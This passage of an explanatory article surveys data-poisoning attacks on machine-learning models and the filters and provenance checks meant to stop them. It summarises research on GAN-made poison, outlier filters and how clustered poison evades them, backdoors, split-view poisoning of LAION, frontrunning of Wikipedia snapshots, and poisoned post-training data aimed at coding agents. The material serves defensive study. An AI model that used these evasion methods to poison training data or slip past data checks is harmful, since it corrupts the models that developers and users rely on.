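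The defender also had 1,000 trusted images, as many as the whole training set, and so could have trained the classifier on those and ignored the untrusted data. The experiment is more informative when the defender has far more untrusted data than trusted data, and the attack was weaker in that situation. When Muñoz-González and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images, the gap in error between the poisoned and clean classifiers shrank. Dilution does not explain this, because the poison share stayed at 20%. The researchers' explanation is that a model is more stable when it learns from more examples.

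An error-specific attack worked better at that size. They trained pGAN on only 3s and 5s, then added its poison to the training data of a classifier that learned all ten digits from 10,000 images. When 4% of the training data was poisoned, the classifier read 13.1% of 3s as 5s, up from 1.1%. Its overall error rose only slightly, because 3s make up about a tenth of the digits. The 400 poisoned images were still numerous compared with the genuine 5s, which make up about 900 of every 10,000 MNIST images.

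### How pGAN compares with flipped labels

Muñoz-González and colleagues compared pGAN with label flipping, but only with flips chosen to be inconspicuous. They flipped the labels of the images of one digit that were closest to the average image of the other digit. With the filter in place, pGAN at α = 0.1 raised the error more than these flips did. It also gave the attacker more control, because it mainly caused one kind of mistake, while the flips increased mistakes in both directions.

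They considered a comparison with unrestricted label flips unfair to pGAN, because such flips are not designed to avoid detection. They expected these flips to do more damage than pGAN when there is no filter. An attacker who knows that nobody checks the data would therefore have little reason to train a GAN.

The researchers also call unrestricted flips "clearly more detectable", citing the work on relabelling by neighbours, but they did not use that defence against pGAN. Their filter came from *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018), where it worked well against poison optimised for damage alone. On spam data, a poison ratio of 20% raised a linear classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the filter brought it down to 12.0%. Label flips were much harder for such filters to detect, and Paudice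 and colleagues concluded that flips were the more harmful attack once the victim used a filter.

The two defences probably give different results on flipped labels because they compare each image with different examples. The filter measures how far an image is from trusted examples with the same label. A 3 labelled "5" may be no further from the nearest 5s than an oddly written 5 is. The relabelling method looks at the nearest examples of any class, which for the same image would mostly be 3s.

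pGAN's success against the filter is thus evidence that it is stealthier than the older optimised attacks, but not that it is stealthier than flipped labels. A direct comparison would run both kinds of poison through the same label check and report how much of each it caught, at the same level of damage. Muñoz-González and colleagues report error rates for pGAN and the inconspicuous flips, but no rejection rates for the flips.

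A human checker might also object to some of pGAN's images. Some of the "5"s look like 3s and differ from genuine 5s mainly in the upper stroke. The researchers argue that this makes them hard to detect automatically, since most pixels still follow the pattern of a 5. A person, though, would see a mislabelled 3. The fake ankle boots are more convincing because they look like high-top sneakers or low boots, and some genuine images are just as ambiguous. The study includes no test with human checkers.

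GAN-made images can still conflict with their labels if the attacker designs them that way. *PoiCGAN*, for example, generates images of one class for the label of another, so each one is in effect a synthetic image with a flipped label.

### The trade-off between stealth and effect

Some tension between stealth and damage is unavoidable, whatever method the attacker uses. Write μ for the distribution of clean examples and ν for the distribution of poison, where an example means an input together with its label. A detector is a rule that flags some set S of possible examples. Its true-positive rate, the fraction of poison it flags, is ν(S). Its false-positive rate, the fraction of clean data it flags, is μ(S). The total variation distance TV(μ, ν), which also set the accuracy of pGAN's best discriminator, is the largest gap between the two distributions over all possible sets, so for any detector

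ν(S) − μ(S) ≤ TV(μ, ν).

If the distance is 0.1, a detector that flags 5% of the clean data can catch at most 15% of the poison.

The same distance limits the damage. With a poison share of λ, the training data follow the mixture (1 − λ)μ + λν. The difference between this mixture and the clean distribution is λ(ν − μ), and therefore

TV(μ, (1 − λ)μ + λν) = λ · TV(μ, ν).

Both quantities are zero if the poison has the same distribution as real data, labels included, so perfectly hidden poison has no effect. An example with a flipped label does not meet this condition. Its image is genuine, but that combination of image and label is rare or absent in clean data.

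The size of the shift in the training data also limits how much the error can rise. A classifier's error rate on the mixture differs from its error rate on clean data by at most λ · TV(μ, ν), so poison can make a bad classifier look better and the best one look worse, each by up to that amount. If training picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the mixture, its error on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most 2λ · TV(μ, ν). With a poison share of 3% and a distance of 0.1, that limit is 0.6 percentage points.

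The limit assumes unlimited data and a model chosen by its number of errors, so real training is less predictable. Most models minimise a loss with no maximum, which means one extreme example can outweigh many ordinary ones, as in Biggio and colleagues' attack with a single image. But extreme examples are also easier to filter out.

The limit also applies only to the average error on clean data. A backdoor causes harm on inputs that contain the trigger, and clean data rarely contain it, so a very small shift can be enough. *Pick your Poison* (2023) measured the success and detectability of backdoor attacks as the number of poisoned examples grew. On CIFAR-10, an attack with five poisoned examples succeeded 69% of the time and had a detectability (AUC) of 0.56. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the BadNets attack succeeded 93% of the time with 4,000 poisoned examples, but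 its detectability was 0.96.

Requiring stealth can weaken even a backdoor attack. Dey and Islam restricted FLIP to label flips where at least a tenth of the example's neighbours already had the new label. The attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.7% for trucks and deer. It fell much more gradually for dogs and cats, because many more inconspicuous flips were available.

### Poison that looks normal one point at a time

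An invented example shows how an attacker can do some damage with points that all look plausible. Suppose a clean dataset has 10,000 points in two classes, A and B. A small region near the boundary between them contains 50 points, 35 from A and 15 from B. The classifier cannot separate the two classes there, so it predicts whichever is more common. The attacker adds 25 points labelled B that resemble the 15 genuine B points.

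| Training data | A points in the region | B points in the region | Prediction | Clean points misclassified there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35 | 15 | A | 15 |
| With 25 added B points | 35 | 40 | B | 35 |

The classifier now gets 70% of the region's clean points wrong instead of 30%. That adds only 20 mistakes among 10,000 points, so the overall error rises by 0.2 percentage points. To raise it by five percentage points, the attacker would need 25 regions like this one and 625 poisoned points, and the data may not contain that many contested regions.

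None of the added points looks odd on its own, because B points were already common in the region. A neighbour check might even make the data worse, because B is now the majority there and the check would tend to relabel the genuine A points as B.

This result is consistent with the limit on detectors. All the poison lies in one small region and is labeled B, but only 15 of the 10,000 clean points fit that description. The distance between the poison and clean distributions is therefore 0.9985, close to its maximum of 1. A defender who knew where to look could flag every B point in the region, which would catch all the poison and only 0.15% of the clean data. The poison share is about 0.25%, so the limit on the rise in error is about 0.5 percentage points. The actual rise of 0.2 points is well within that limit.

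The total variation distance describes the best possible detector, which has to know what the poison looks like, but a real defender does not know which region the attacker chose. No single point reveals the poisoning, because the evidence is the number of B points. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves a related result, that a poisoned item cannot be exchangeable with clean data. This means that the item cannot trade places with clean items without changing the probability of the whole dataset. The proof leaves open whether a poisoned item considered alone could have the same distribution as clean data.

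To find the excess, a defender would need a good estimate of how many B points the region should contain. Suppose they have 1,000 trusted points, as in the pGAN tests. If the poisoned data were representative, about four of the trusted points would be B points from this region, while the true clean rate would produce only one or two. But even if the expected number were four, chance alone would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the defender could not conclude much. They would also have to repeat the comparison for some 200 regions of the same size, without knowing where one region ends and the next begins. With 10,000 trusted points, they would expect 40 B points and observe about 15, which would be convincing, but a defender with that much trusted data could train on it directly.

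## What do outlier filters check, and what gets past them?

A defender who does not know what the poison looks like has to choose a measure of how unusual an example is and delete the examples that score highest. An attacker who knows or guesses the measure can keep every poisoned example within the range the filter accepts, or place many of them close together so that none looks isolated. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, combined the two tactics and got past five common filters.

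### Five ways to score an example

The defender in these experiments has no trusted data, so they estimate what is normal from the whole training set, including the poison, and then delete the highest-scoring 5% of each class. In the table, x is an example's list of features, y is its label, and μ(y) is the average of all training examples with that label.

| Filter | Score | Poison it can catch |
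|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | length of x − μ(y) | Far from its own class in any direction |
| Slab | size of (μ(1) − μ(2)) · (x − μ(y)) | Far from its class centre along the line joining the two centres |
| Training loss | ℓ(f(x; ŵ), y), with ŵ trained on all the data | In conflict with what the model learned from the rest |
| Subspace (SVD) | length of the part of x outside the main directions of the data | Unusual combinations of features |
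| Nearest neighbours | distance from x to its fifth-nearest training example | Isolated from all other examples |

The distance filter weights every feature equally. An email has thousands of word counts, most of them irrelevant to whether it is spam, so ordinary variation in those can hide a shift in the few that matter. The slab filter therefore uses only the direction in which the two class averages differ. The loss filter also concentrates on the relevant directions, but takes them from a trained model.

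The subspace filter uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the data, then measures how much of an example those directions do not capture. The nearest-neighbour filter uses only the distance between an example and its neighbours, whereas Paudice and colleagues' defence against flipped labels also compares the neighbours' labels.

### What 3% poison did

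Koh and colleagues attacked linear support vector machines with a poison ratio of 3%. On the Enron spam dataset, which has 4,137 training emails, this meant about 124 poisoned emails, and the error rate rose from 3% to 24%. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews classified as favourable or unfavourable, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. The defender used one filter at a time, and these results are for whichever filter worked best.

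Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, did much worse. A version of Biggio and colleagues' attack never raised the error on Enron above 10%, even with an added step that kept the poison within the distance and slab limits. Flipped labels were also far less effective than the new attacks. Paudice and colleagues had found the opposite, but they compared flipped labels with poison optimised only for damage.

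Images were harder to attack than text. One of the three new methods had no appreciable effect on a classifier of 1s and 7s, but raised the error of a classifier of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%. Another raised the error of a classifier of all ten digits from 7.5% to 13.7%. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text data were more vulnerable because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate.

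The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training method. Knowing the training method mattered most against the loss filter, which prevented much of the damage when the defender stopped after a single pass through the data or minimised a different loss. The attacks stayed effective against the other four filters.

### Why the filters failed

Grouping the poison defeats any filter that is sensitive to a handful of points. If an attacker places six nearly identical examples together, each has five very close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter gives all six a score near zero, however far they are from genuine data. Repeated poison also weakens the subspace filter by pulling the main directions of the data towards itself. Grouping helps against the loss filter too, because a model that fits one copy fits them all, which reduces the total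 loss more than fitting one stray point would.

Koh and colleagues proved that grouping poisoned points need not weaken the attack, even though the attacker can no longer spread them around. For a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, if the filter's permitted region for each class is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then any model that a set of poisoned points can produce can also be produced by just two distinct points, one per class, repeated as often as necessary. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

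Grouping poison points together does little against the distance and slab filters, because 3% poison can hardly move the average of a class. But because the average is so stable, an attacker can calculate the filters' limits in advance and search for the most harmful point inside them.

The loss filter is harder for an attacker to plan for, because its scores depend on the model that the poison will produce. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a target model first. They looked for a "decoy" model that makes many mistakes on test data but still fits the clean training data tolerably well, then designed poison that would lead training towards the decoy and have a low loss under it. If the attack works, the trained model fits the poison, so the poison no longer stands out by having a high loss. One decoy-based attack took 27 seconds to raise the error on Enron to 17%, while the attack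 without decoys took nearly five hours.

The distance filter mattered most, because without it an attacker could move poison arbitrarily far away and do unlimited damage. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points, and the nearest-neighbour and subspace filters had almost no effect.

Stronger regularisation is a doubtful remedy. Regularisation penalises large parameters, which limits how much any single example can affect the model. But when Koh and colleagues increased it without changing the poison or the distance filter, the error generally rose. Their explanation is that a heavily regularised model cannot fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well. The loss filter sometimes caught more poison under stronger regularisation, which partly offsets this.

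All of these were linear models, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the attacks would work on neural networks. They also optimised their poison directly, without a GAN. pGAN's images passed a distance filter too, by resembling typical genuine images. Some of Koh and colleagues' poisoned emails, by contrast, may not correspond to any grammatical text. A person might notice such emails, but Koh and colleagues assumed there was too much data for anyone to read.

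### Looking inside the network

Distances between raw images are a poor guide to their content, so filters for deep networks usually compare the features a network extracts from the images. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, takes all the examples with one label, finds the direction in which their features vary most, and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. This works if the poison forms a distinct group within its label. Sever, from the same year, looks for outliers among the examples' gradients, removes those examples, retrains the model and repeats.

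In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues tested spectral signatures on eight backdoors in CIFAR-10. They measured how accurately the retrained network classified images containing the trigger. Against two of the attacks with correct labels, the filter raised accuracy from 76% and 42% to about 85%, close to normal. Against three of the four attacks with wrong labels, accuracy was 31%, 14% and 13%, little better than with no filter.

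Features are unreliable evidence partly because the network that produces them may have learned from the poison. Dey and Islam's poisoned network, for example, placed mislabelled dogs among the cats. An attacker can also target the features directly, as Shafahi and colleagues did with their dog and fish pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues point to later attacks whose designers expected defenders to look for a separate group of features and made poison that did not form one.

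In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) examined why such filters miss poison aimed at a single target image. One attack they studied, Gradient Matching, slightly alters correctly labelled images so that training on them changes the network much as training on the target with a false label would. When the network learned from scratch, a particular 8% or so of the 500 poisoned images was enough for the attack to succeed, and it failed without them.

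These effective images did not have the highest loss, so deleting high-loss examples removed mostly clean data. Their features could lie inside either class or between the two, depending on the stage of training. Their gradients were a better way to identify them. Each effective image starts from a different picture, and its gradient moves towards the target's along its own path, so for much of the training it resembles neither the gradients of its class nor those of the other poisoned images. Yang and colleagues built a defence called EPIC that repeatedly groups the examples by gradient and drops any that end up alone.

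*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) retested EPIC on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. EPIC cut Gradient Matching's success rate from 75–100% to 5–10%, but it deleted about 40% of the training set. Only about 58 of the deleted images were poisoned, whereas deleting that many images at random would have removed about 200 poisoned ones. Perhaps the 58 included most of the effective ones, which would fit Yang and colleagues' account. The network's accuracy on ordinary images also fell from 95% to 88%.

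### Is a planted feature different from a natural one?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can find backdoors in general, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a picture contained a hat. Hats do occur in ImageNet, though rarely, and the altered pictures still show cats, so neither the pictures nor their labels are wrong.

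Some patterns act as triggers without an attacker planting them. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on unaltered ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball", and other researchers had found that antlers do the same for deer in CIFAR-10. A filter that removed every pattern with this effect would delete the tennis balls and antlers, which the network needs to recognise those classes. If the filter kept them, there would be no obvious basis for removing the hats.

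This is an argument from examples, and it leaves room for filters that rely on assumptions about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues found assumptions of this kind in all the defences they reviewed, each with its own way of failing:

- **Separate features.** Spectral signatures and similar filters fail when the attacker makes the poison's features blend in.
- **A small or simple trigger.** A hat is neither, yet it looks ordinary.
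- **No benefit to clean accuracy.** Some defences look for examples that do not help the model classify clean data. Correctly labelled poison can help, because it still shows the network what the class looks like.
- **Common features are enough.** Some defences guarantee that no small group of examples can change the result. They also suppress rare but genuine features, so accuracy suffers.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength as the change in the model's output, on examples with the feature, when the training set gains one more such example. If g(k) is the average output after training on k examples with the feature, its strength is

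s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A backdoor has to be strong at some point, because the trigger must go from having no effect on the model's output to controlling it. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

The assumption held at first in seven of the eight experiments. In the other, 5% of the training data was poisoned, and the network had learned the trigger so thoroughly that one more example made no difference. The trigger stood out only when the researchers estimated strength from smaller samples of the data.

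Their filter restored accuracy on images with the trigger to at least 83% in every case, but it required training 100,000 networks for each experiment and deleted at least a tenth of the data. When 1.5% of the data was poisoned, at least 85% of the deleted images were therefore clean. A method that needed less computation, based on the assumption that poison does not improve accuracy on clean images, did about as well in most experiments, although it restored accuracy to only 71% in one.

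The hats in these pictures looked pasted on. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that careful editing or a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, could blend them in so well that even a person would notice nothing unusual.

### Using GANs to detect poison

A defender can try to learn a filter's assumptions about clean data from trusted examples. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this with two GANs. The first learns from the trusted examples and generates more, until there are as many as in the original training set. The second trains on this enlarged set, and its discriminator becomes the filter. An example counts as poison if its score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average. Chen and colleagues call this discriminator a "mimic model" because it is meant to stand in for a classifier trained only on clean data.

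In Chen and colleagues' main tests of De-Pois, the defender trusted 20% of the training data and the poison ratio was 20%. De-Pois detected 71% of pGAN's poison on CIFAR-10, with the detectability weight α at 0.5, and 95% of flipped labels on a set of 862 points with two features each. The difference may be due to the data, so these rates don't settle the comparison that Muñoz-González and colleagues left out. Chen and colleagues do observe that pGAN's poison becomes harder to detect as α rises.

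The De-Pois paper gives no separate false-alarm rate. Its F1 scores, which combine the fraction of poison found with the fraction of flagged examples that are poison, suggest that about 30% of the flagged examples were clean in the pGAN test and about 5% in the label-flipping test. Sever found 94% of the same flipped labels but raised more false alarms, and its overall accuracy was 84%, compared with 93% for De-Pois.

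Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter, but Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq did, on MNIST, in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (2022). They trained copies of the discriminator and the classifier to imitate the originals' outputs, then altered each image to fool both copies. At worst, the real discriminator recognised only about 21% of the altered images, almost the same as when the attacker had direct access to it.

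But the alterations were large. Anani and colleagues chose 0.7 as the smallest effective change per pixel for an attacker working from copies, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. They note that changes above about 0.4 are obvious to a person, although the discriminator misses them. They did not retrain a classifier on the images that got through, so they showed that an attacker can evade De-Pois but not how much damage would follow.

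A simpler approach is to train an ordinary GAN on clean images and use its discriminator as the filter. Smutny (2025) trained a discriminator this way for each MNIST digit, using 1,000 clean images, and tested them on wrong labels and on images with added noise. The discriminator for 0s gave other digits clearly lower scores, but the one for 4s scored 1s and 9s higher than genuine 4s, so a 9 mislabelled as a 4 would pass.

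The discriminators caught all the noisy images once the noise reached 0.2 to 0.3 per pixel, depending on the digit. But Smutny set the threshold at the average score of clean images. If clean scores are spread evenly around their average, this threshold flags about half of the clean data. Smutny treats false alarms as a minor problem, since they only add images for a person to review, and recommends the method as a first check alongside others. The tests included neither GAN-made poison nor an attacker who adapted to the discriminator.

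Koh and colleagues doubted in 2018 that better generative models would solve the problem, because an attacker can shift the data's averages even if the defender has a perfect model of clean data. Suppose, for instance, that clean data points have 10,000 independent features, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical point then lies about 100 units (the square root of 10,000) from the centre.

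The attacker picks one pattern of pluses and minuses and sets each feature of every poisoned example to +1 or −1 to match. These examples also lie exactly 100 units from the centre, so a perfect model of the clean distribution would give them at least as high a likelihood as a typical genuine example. Genuine examples point in all directions and cancel out in the average, but the poisoned ones all point the same way. If they make up 3% of the data, they move the average by 3 units, which is three times the standard deviation of a single feature. A filter that scores examples one at a time would miss this shift, but one that checks for an unusual concentration of examples in some direction might catch it.

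### Starting from known poison

Han and colleagues designed SAGE, a filter that compares each training image with a small set of verified examples, which includes poisoned images as well as clean ones. Their main tests on CIFAR-10 used 22 examples: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images.

A network trained on 22 images would simply memorise them. SAGE therefore takes its features from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs, and learns nothing further from the suspect data. For each training image it computes

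score = Σ exp(τ · s(j)) · g(j) / Σ exp(τ · s(j)),

where both sums run over the verified examples. Here s(j) is the image's similarity to verified example j, g(j) is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ is a constant that controls how much the closest matches dominate. The defender deletes any image that scores 0.5 or more. Clean references outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one, so an image has to be markedly more similar to the known poison to reach that score.

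Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three attacks that use correctly labelled images to make a network misclassify one target. It caught at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and cut the attacks' success rates, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the images it deleted were clean, but these were at most about 1% of all the clean images. The network's accuracy on ordinary images still fell by up to five percentage points.

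SAGE did less well in other settings. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught about half of the poison, which still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoor attacks with correct labels on CIFAR-10, it cut success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. FLARE, a competing filter, cut the same rates to 10% or less, but it deleted so much data that the network's accuracy fell to around 50%.

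Detection rates also vary considerably between attacks. Deep k-NN flags an image when its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours in feature space. It found at most 44% of the poison in Han and colleagues' tests, but more than 90% in Chen and colleagues' experiments with another attack of the same kind.

Most of the work in using SAGE is finding the two poisoned examples it needs. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a checker would have to inspect about 200 random images to come across two, and would then have to recognise them. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with correct labels. At that rate, the checker would have to inspect about 1,400 images to identify two. The choice of clean examples also matters. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class,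 SAGE deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to SAGE. They argue that such an attacker would struggle to imitate the verified clean examples, because the defender chooses these after the poisoning. The attacker would have a better chance by making the poisoned images less similar to one another, so that knowing two of them reveals little about the rest. Han and colleagues expect this to weaken each image's effect, but have not measured by how much. They also did not try SAGE on GAN-made poison, so it is unknown whether two of a generator's images would be enough to identify the others.

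## Can checking where data came from catch synthetic poison?

Outlier filters judge an example by its content, which an attacker can make look ordinary. A defender can also check the example's provenance, the record of where it came from, who made it and what has happened to it since. This catches synthetic poison if the poison comes from a source the defender can single out, replaces a file that someone has already recorded, or comes from a generator that marks its output, but a careful attacker can often avoid all three.

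Checking provenance also does not show whether an example would harm the model. *The Poisoning Tool With Millions of Downloads* (Ivezic, 2022, revised 2026) describes how artists use a tool called Nightshade to poison their own pictures against companies that collect them without permission. A poisoned picture can come from its real author, arrive exactly as published, and show something a person painted.

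### Testing each source's data as a group

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, combined a record of sources with a test for harm. They considered models that learn from many sensors, user accounts or credit cards, of which an attacker controls only some. The defender trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except the data from source i, then compares the two on a set of trusted examples. With D for the untrusted data, D(i) for the part from source i, and A for the resulting model's accuracy on the trusted set, the defender deletes source i if

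A(D without D(i)) > A(D).

The defender repeats this for each source. An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), makes a similar comparison for individual examples. One poisoned example may barely affect the model, but all the data from a compromised sensor may affect it noticeably. Grouping data by source also takes less computation, because the defender retrains the model for each source instead of for each example.

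The method needs a record of sources that the attacker cannot forge. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who misreports a credit card transaction but cannot change which account it belongs to.

In the first experiment, ten honest devices and two compromised ones supplied 1,000 artificial data points, 200 of them poisoned. The attacker made the poisoned points by flipping the labels of genuine points and shifting their features. Without a defence, the poison lowered accuracy by about 20%. The source filter needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it came close to the accuracy of a model trained without poison.

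The results were less consistent when the researchers varied the share of compromised devices. The table gives average accuracy when each device supplied 50 points. There were two classes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Compromised devices | No defence | RONI (improved version) | Source filter | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 93% |
| 20% | 62% | 66% | 73% | 93% |
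| 30% | 50% | 51% | 73% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 56% | 91% |

With 10% of the devices compromised, the model performed slightly worse with the filter than with no defence, probably because the filter deleted data from honest devices. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such mistakes are harmful when each deletion removes many examples. The filter did better with half the devices compromised than with 30%, which suggests that the individual figures are noisy. In another run, with 100 points per device, it didn't improve the model once half the devices were compromised.

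The second experiment used Biggio and colleagues' 2012 attack on a classifier of handwritten 4s and 0s. With 150 trusted images, the filter worked nearly as well as removing all the poison. But the training set contained only 120 images, so the defender could have trained on the trusted ones instead.

A second version of the method needs no trusted data. The defender splits each source's data into a training half and an evaluation half, and leaves out both halves when testing that source. Otherwise, a compromised source's own data would be used to judge it. Baracaldo and colleagues showed this problem with 200 genuine points and 30 poisoned ones. Deleting the poison from the training half moved the decision boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to its correct position at 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation half still contained poison, and the better model's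 correct classifications of those points counted as errors. When they deleted the poison from both halves, accuracy rose to 93%. They left a fuller test of this version for later work.

### Spreading the poison, or borrowing a good name

In all these experiments, each device sent either only poisoned data or only clean data, depending on whether it was compromised. Baracaldo and colleagues also assumed that sources act independently and left colluding sources for future research.

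An attacker with many accounts could make the test much less sensitive. Suppose 200 accounts each contribute one poisoned example. When the defender leaves out one account, the other 199 examples still poison the model, so the models trained with and without that account perform almost equally well. With 280 trusted examples, measured accuracy can change only in steps of 0.36 percentage points, and the effect of a single account could easily be smaller than that. A generator helps the attacker do this because it can make a different image for every account with little effort.

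Mixing poison with good data would also help the attacker. If an account sends 95 useful examples and 5 poisoned ones, the model may do worse without that account, so the defender will keep it. Poison from an account the defender already trusts is even less likely to be caught, because the method tests only untrusted data. This poison could also end up in the trusted set and distort the test for every other source.

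Baracaldo and colleagues designed their method against attackers who want to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor hardly affects accuracy on ordinary data, as the stop signs in *BadNets* showed, so leaving out its source would produce no visible improvement. The defender could measure a specific kind of error instead, but would have to know which error to look for.

### Buying a piece of a dataset

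Recording the original source of each image does not protect many large datasets, because the picture at that source can change later. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. Its maintainers do not distribute the images, so each user has to download them from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have since expired. Anyone can buy an expired name and put a different picture at the same address.

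Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), because the maintainer and the later user see different pictures. They calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. The attacker cannot change the captions, but can choose to replace images whose captions suit the attack.

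To test the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They chose images with suitable captions from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

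Carlini and colleagues also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no signs that someone had already carried out such an attack. The only suspicious domain in one dataset belonged to a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement.

### What a hash can and cannot stop

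A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If the maintainer publishes the hash h = H(x) of each original picture x, a user who later downloads a picture x′ keeps it only if

H(x′) = h.

Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning however realistic the replacement image is, because the check doesn't depend on what the image looks like. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes of their images, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download program. But hashes only work if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, yet only one of the six popular download scripts the researchers examined for each dataset checked them.

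Exact matching also rejects a lot of harmless data. Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images, which changes the hash, so requiring a match would have discarded 62% of the images still online.

A perceptual hash tolerates such changes by giving similar pictures similar codes. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its code matches the original's. Some poison might not need adjusting, because several of the attacks on image classifiers make only faint changes to genuine photographs, and the hash could tolerate those too.

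Neither kind of hash helps if the poison is already there when the maintainer computes it:

| How the poison gets in | Does an exact hash stop it? |
|---|---|
| The attacker takes over a web address after the maintainer has recorded the picture | Yes, because the new picture does not match |
| The attacker publishes a poisoned picture before the maintainer collects it | No, because the maintainer records the hash of the poison |
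| The attacker edits a page just before the maintainer copies it | No, for the same reason |
| The attacker controls the maintainer's account | No, because the attacker can publish matching hashes |

The third route is called frontrunning. Wikipedia releases copies of all its articles twice a month, and developers train language models on these copies instead of the live site. The copying program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a particular article. An attacker could add false text just before then, and the copy would keep it even if an editor removed it from the live page minutes later.

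The researchers used records of past edits, without making any themselves, to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. This allows for malicious edits that would come too late or that editors would remove in time. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they studied, and the highest was 25.3%. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would make such large attacks unlikely, but an attacker may need to poison only a few articles.

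Wikipedia could make poisoning harder by copying its articles in random order over 24 hours. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would keep 89.5% of them safe from randomly timed edits. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. Editors reverse about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism left after five minutes to about a fifth. Both remedies depend on editors noticing the poison, so an attacker could choose pages that few people read or make changes that look valid to a person.

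### Signed records

Content credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), show who vouches for a file, which a hash alone does not. They attach a statement of how the file was made and edited, along with a hash of its content. A camera, an editing program or a publisher signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the content or the statement, the check fails.

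*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* proposes similar protection for the whole training process, with cryptographic authentication for the data, the training software, and the finished model.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file, which may still be poisoned or mislabeled. Missing credentials are weak evidence of poisoning, because many harmless pictures never had any and someone can strip them from a picture that did. A defender who accepted only signed images would have to exclude much of what is on the web.

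Attackers can also steal the ability to sign. *AI Security Incident Case*, an account by the security company NSFOCUS of a software worm called Miasma, describes how this happened in June 2026. The attackers hijacked a trusted publisher's credentials for releasing software, then distributed malicious versions of 32 packages with integrity signatures attached. Poisoned training data from a hijacked account could pass a signature check in the same way.

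Developers who download ready-made datasets and models rely on the publisher's honesty. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, covers attacks on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. The poison reaches the developer in a dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) for post-training, the further training of an existing model. It can let the attacker run commands on someone else's computer, which is called remote code execution. A hash would confirm that the developer received what the publisher released, but it would not detect poison that the publisher had added before release.

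### Recognising a machine-made example

To keep out GAN-made poison, a defender could try to exclude all machine-generated data. One way is to look for a watermark, a hidden pattern that some generators add to their output and that a matching program can read. Watermarks can identify synthetic images from companies that add them. But an attacker doesn't have to use those companies' generators, and a generator the attacker trained, as in pGAN, has no watermark unless the attacker adds one.

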